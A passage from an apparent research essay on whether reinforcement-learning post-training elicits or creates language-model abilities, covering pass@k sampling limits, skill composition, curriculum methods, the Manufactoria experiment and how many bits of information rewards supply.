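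This is hard to describe as making existing successes more frequent. The base model never succeeded in 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. The rate might still have been 1 in 100,000, because no finite number of samples can distinguish a tiny probability from zero, as Qu (2026) notes in *Primitives and Paths*. But if a definition allowed 100,000 samples, the model would count as having far more abilities than it would under the budgets of up to about 1,000 samples that Yue and colleagues considered realistic.

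The base model presumably had many of the component skills, such as following a rule and keeping track of a sequence. Qu therefore asks separately whether a model can sometimes produce a whole solution and whether it can carry out the individual steps when someone else arranges them. If it can do both, training only has to make whole solutions more frequent. If it can do the steps but never produces a whole solution, training has to teach it to combine the steps.

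In one experiment that Qu describes, researchers taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to compute $f(g(x))$, which it had never seen. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning could combine skills, but only when the model had learned the components well enough. In Qu's own experiments on three small models, knowing the components was not sufficient. Some models could do every step reliably but never sampled a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not improve them until they had received a modest amount of training on worked combinations.

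Other ways of producing the first successes also add information. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) got a model to solve a task it had failed by mixing easier versions into the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) had a teacher help with a few problems near the limit of what the model could solve. This improved pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone, but part of the improvement came from the teacher. In the Manufactoria experiment, nobody showed the model a solution, so anything it learned came from its own attempts and their scores.

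### The cost of recognising a right answer

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* classifies training as elicitation if it only increases the reliability of behaviours that were already accessible to the model. Yue and colleagues measure access by the number of samples drawn, which leaves out the work of identifying a correct one. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of the $k$ samples is correct, even if nobody could tell which. They use this measure to find the limits of a model's reasoning and acknowledge that practical methods, such as voting among the samples, may miss the right answer.

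In the example with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the checker supplies the 10 bits needed to pick out the right sample. Automatic tests make this easy for many programs. The SmartVault's owners have no such check, so a thousand conflicting reports about the camera would be useless to them. Someone with no checker gets much more from a trained model that is usually right the first time, even if the base model has a higher pass@256.

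Training moves most of this effort to an earlier stage. The 450 steps of the Manufactoria run used about 350,000 attempts, about as many as a base model would need to answer 500 questions at 693 samples each. The trained model can then answer new questions of the same kind without a checker.

Evidence of new abilities is also incomplete, because scores before and after training don't measure how much information the rewards supplied. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most 1 bit, and only about 0.08 bits when 1% of attempts succeed. At that rate, 350,000 attempts could supply up to 28,000 bits, and the earlier partial credit supplied more. Selecting one rare success takes only 10 bits, while 28,000 would be enough to teach a lot about a small family of puzzles. The total also excludes the researchers' search for a sequence of rewards that worked.
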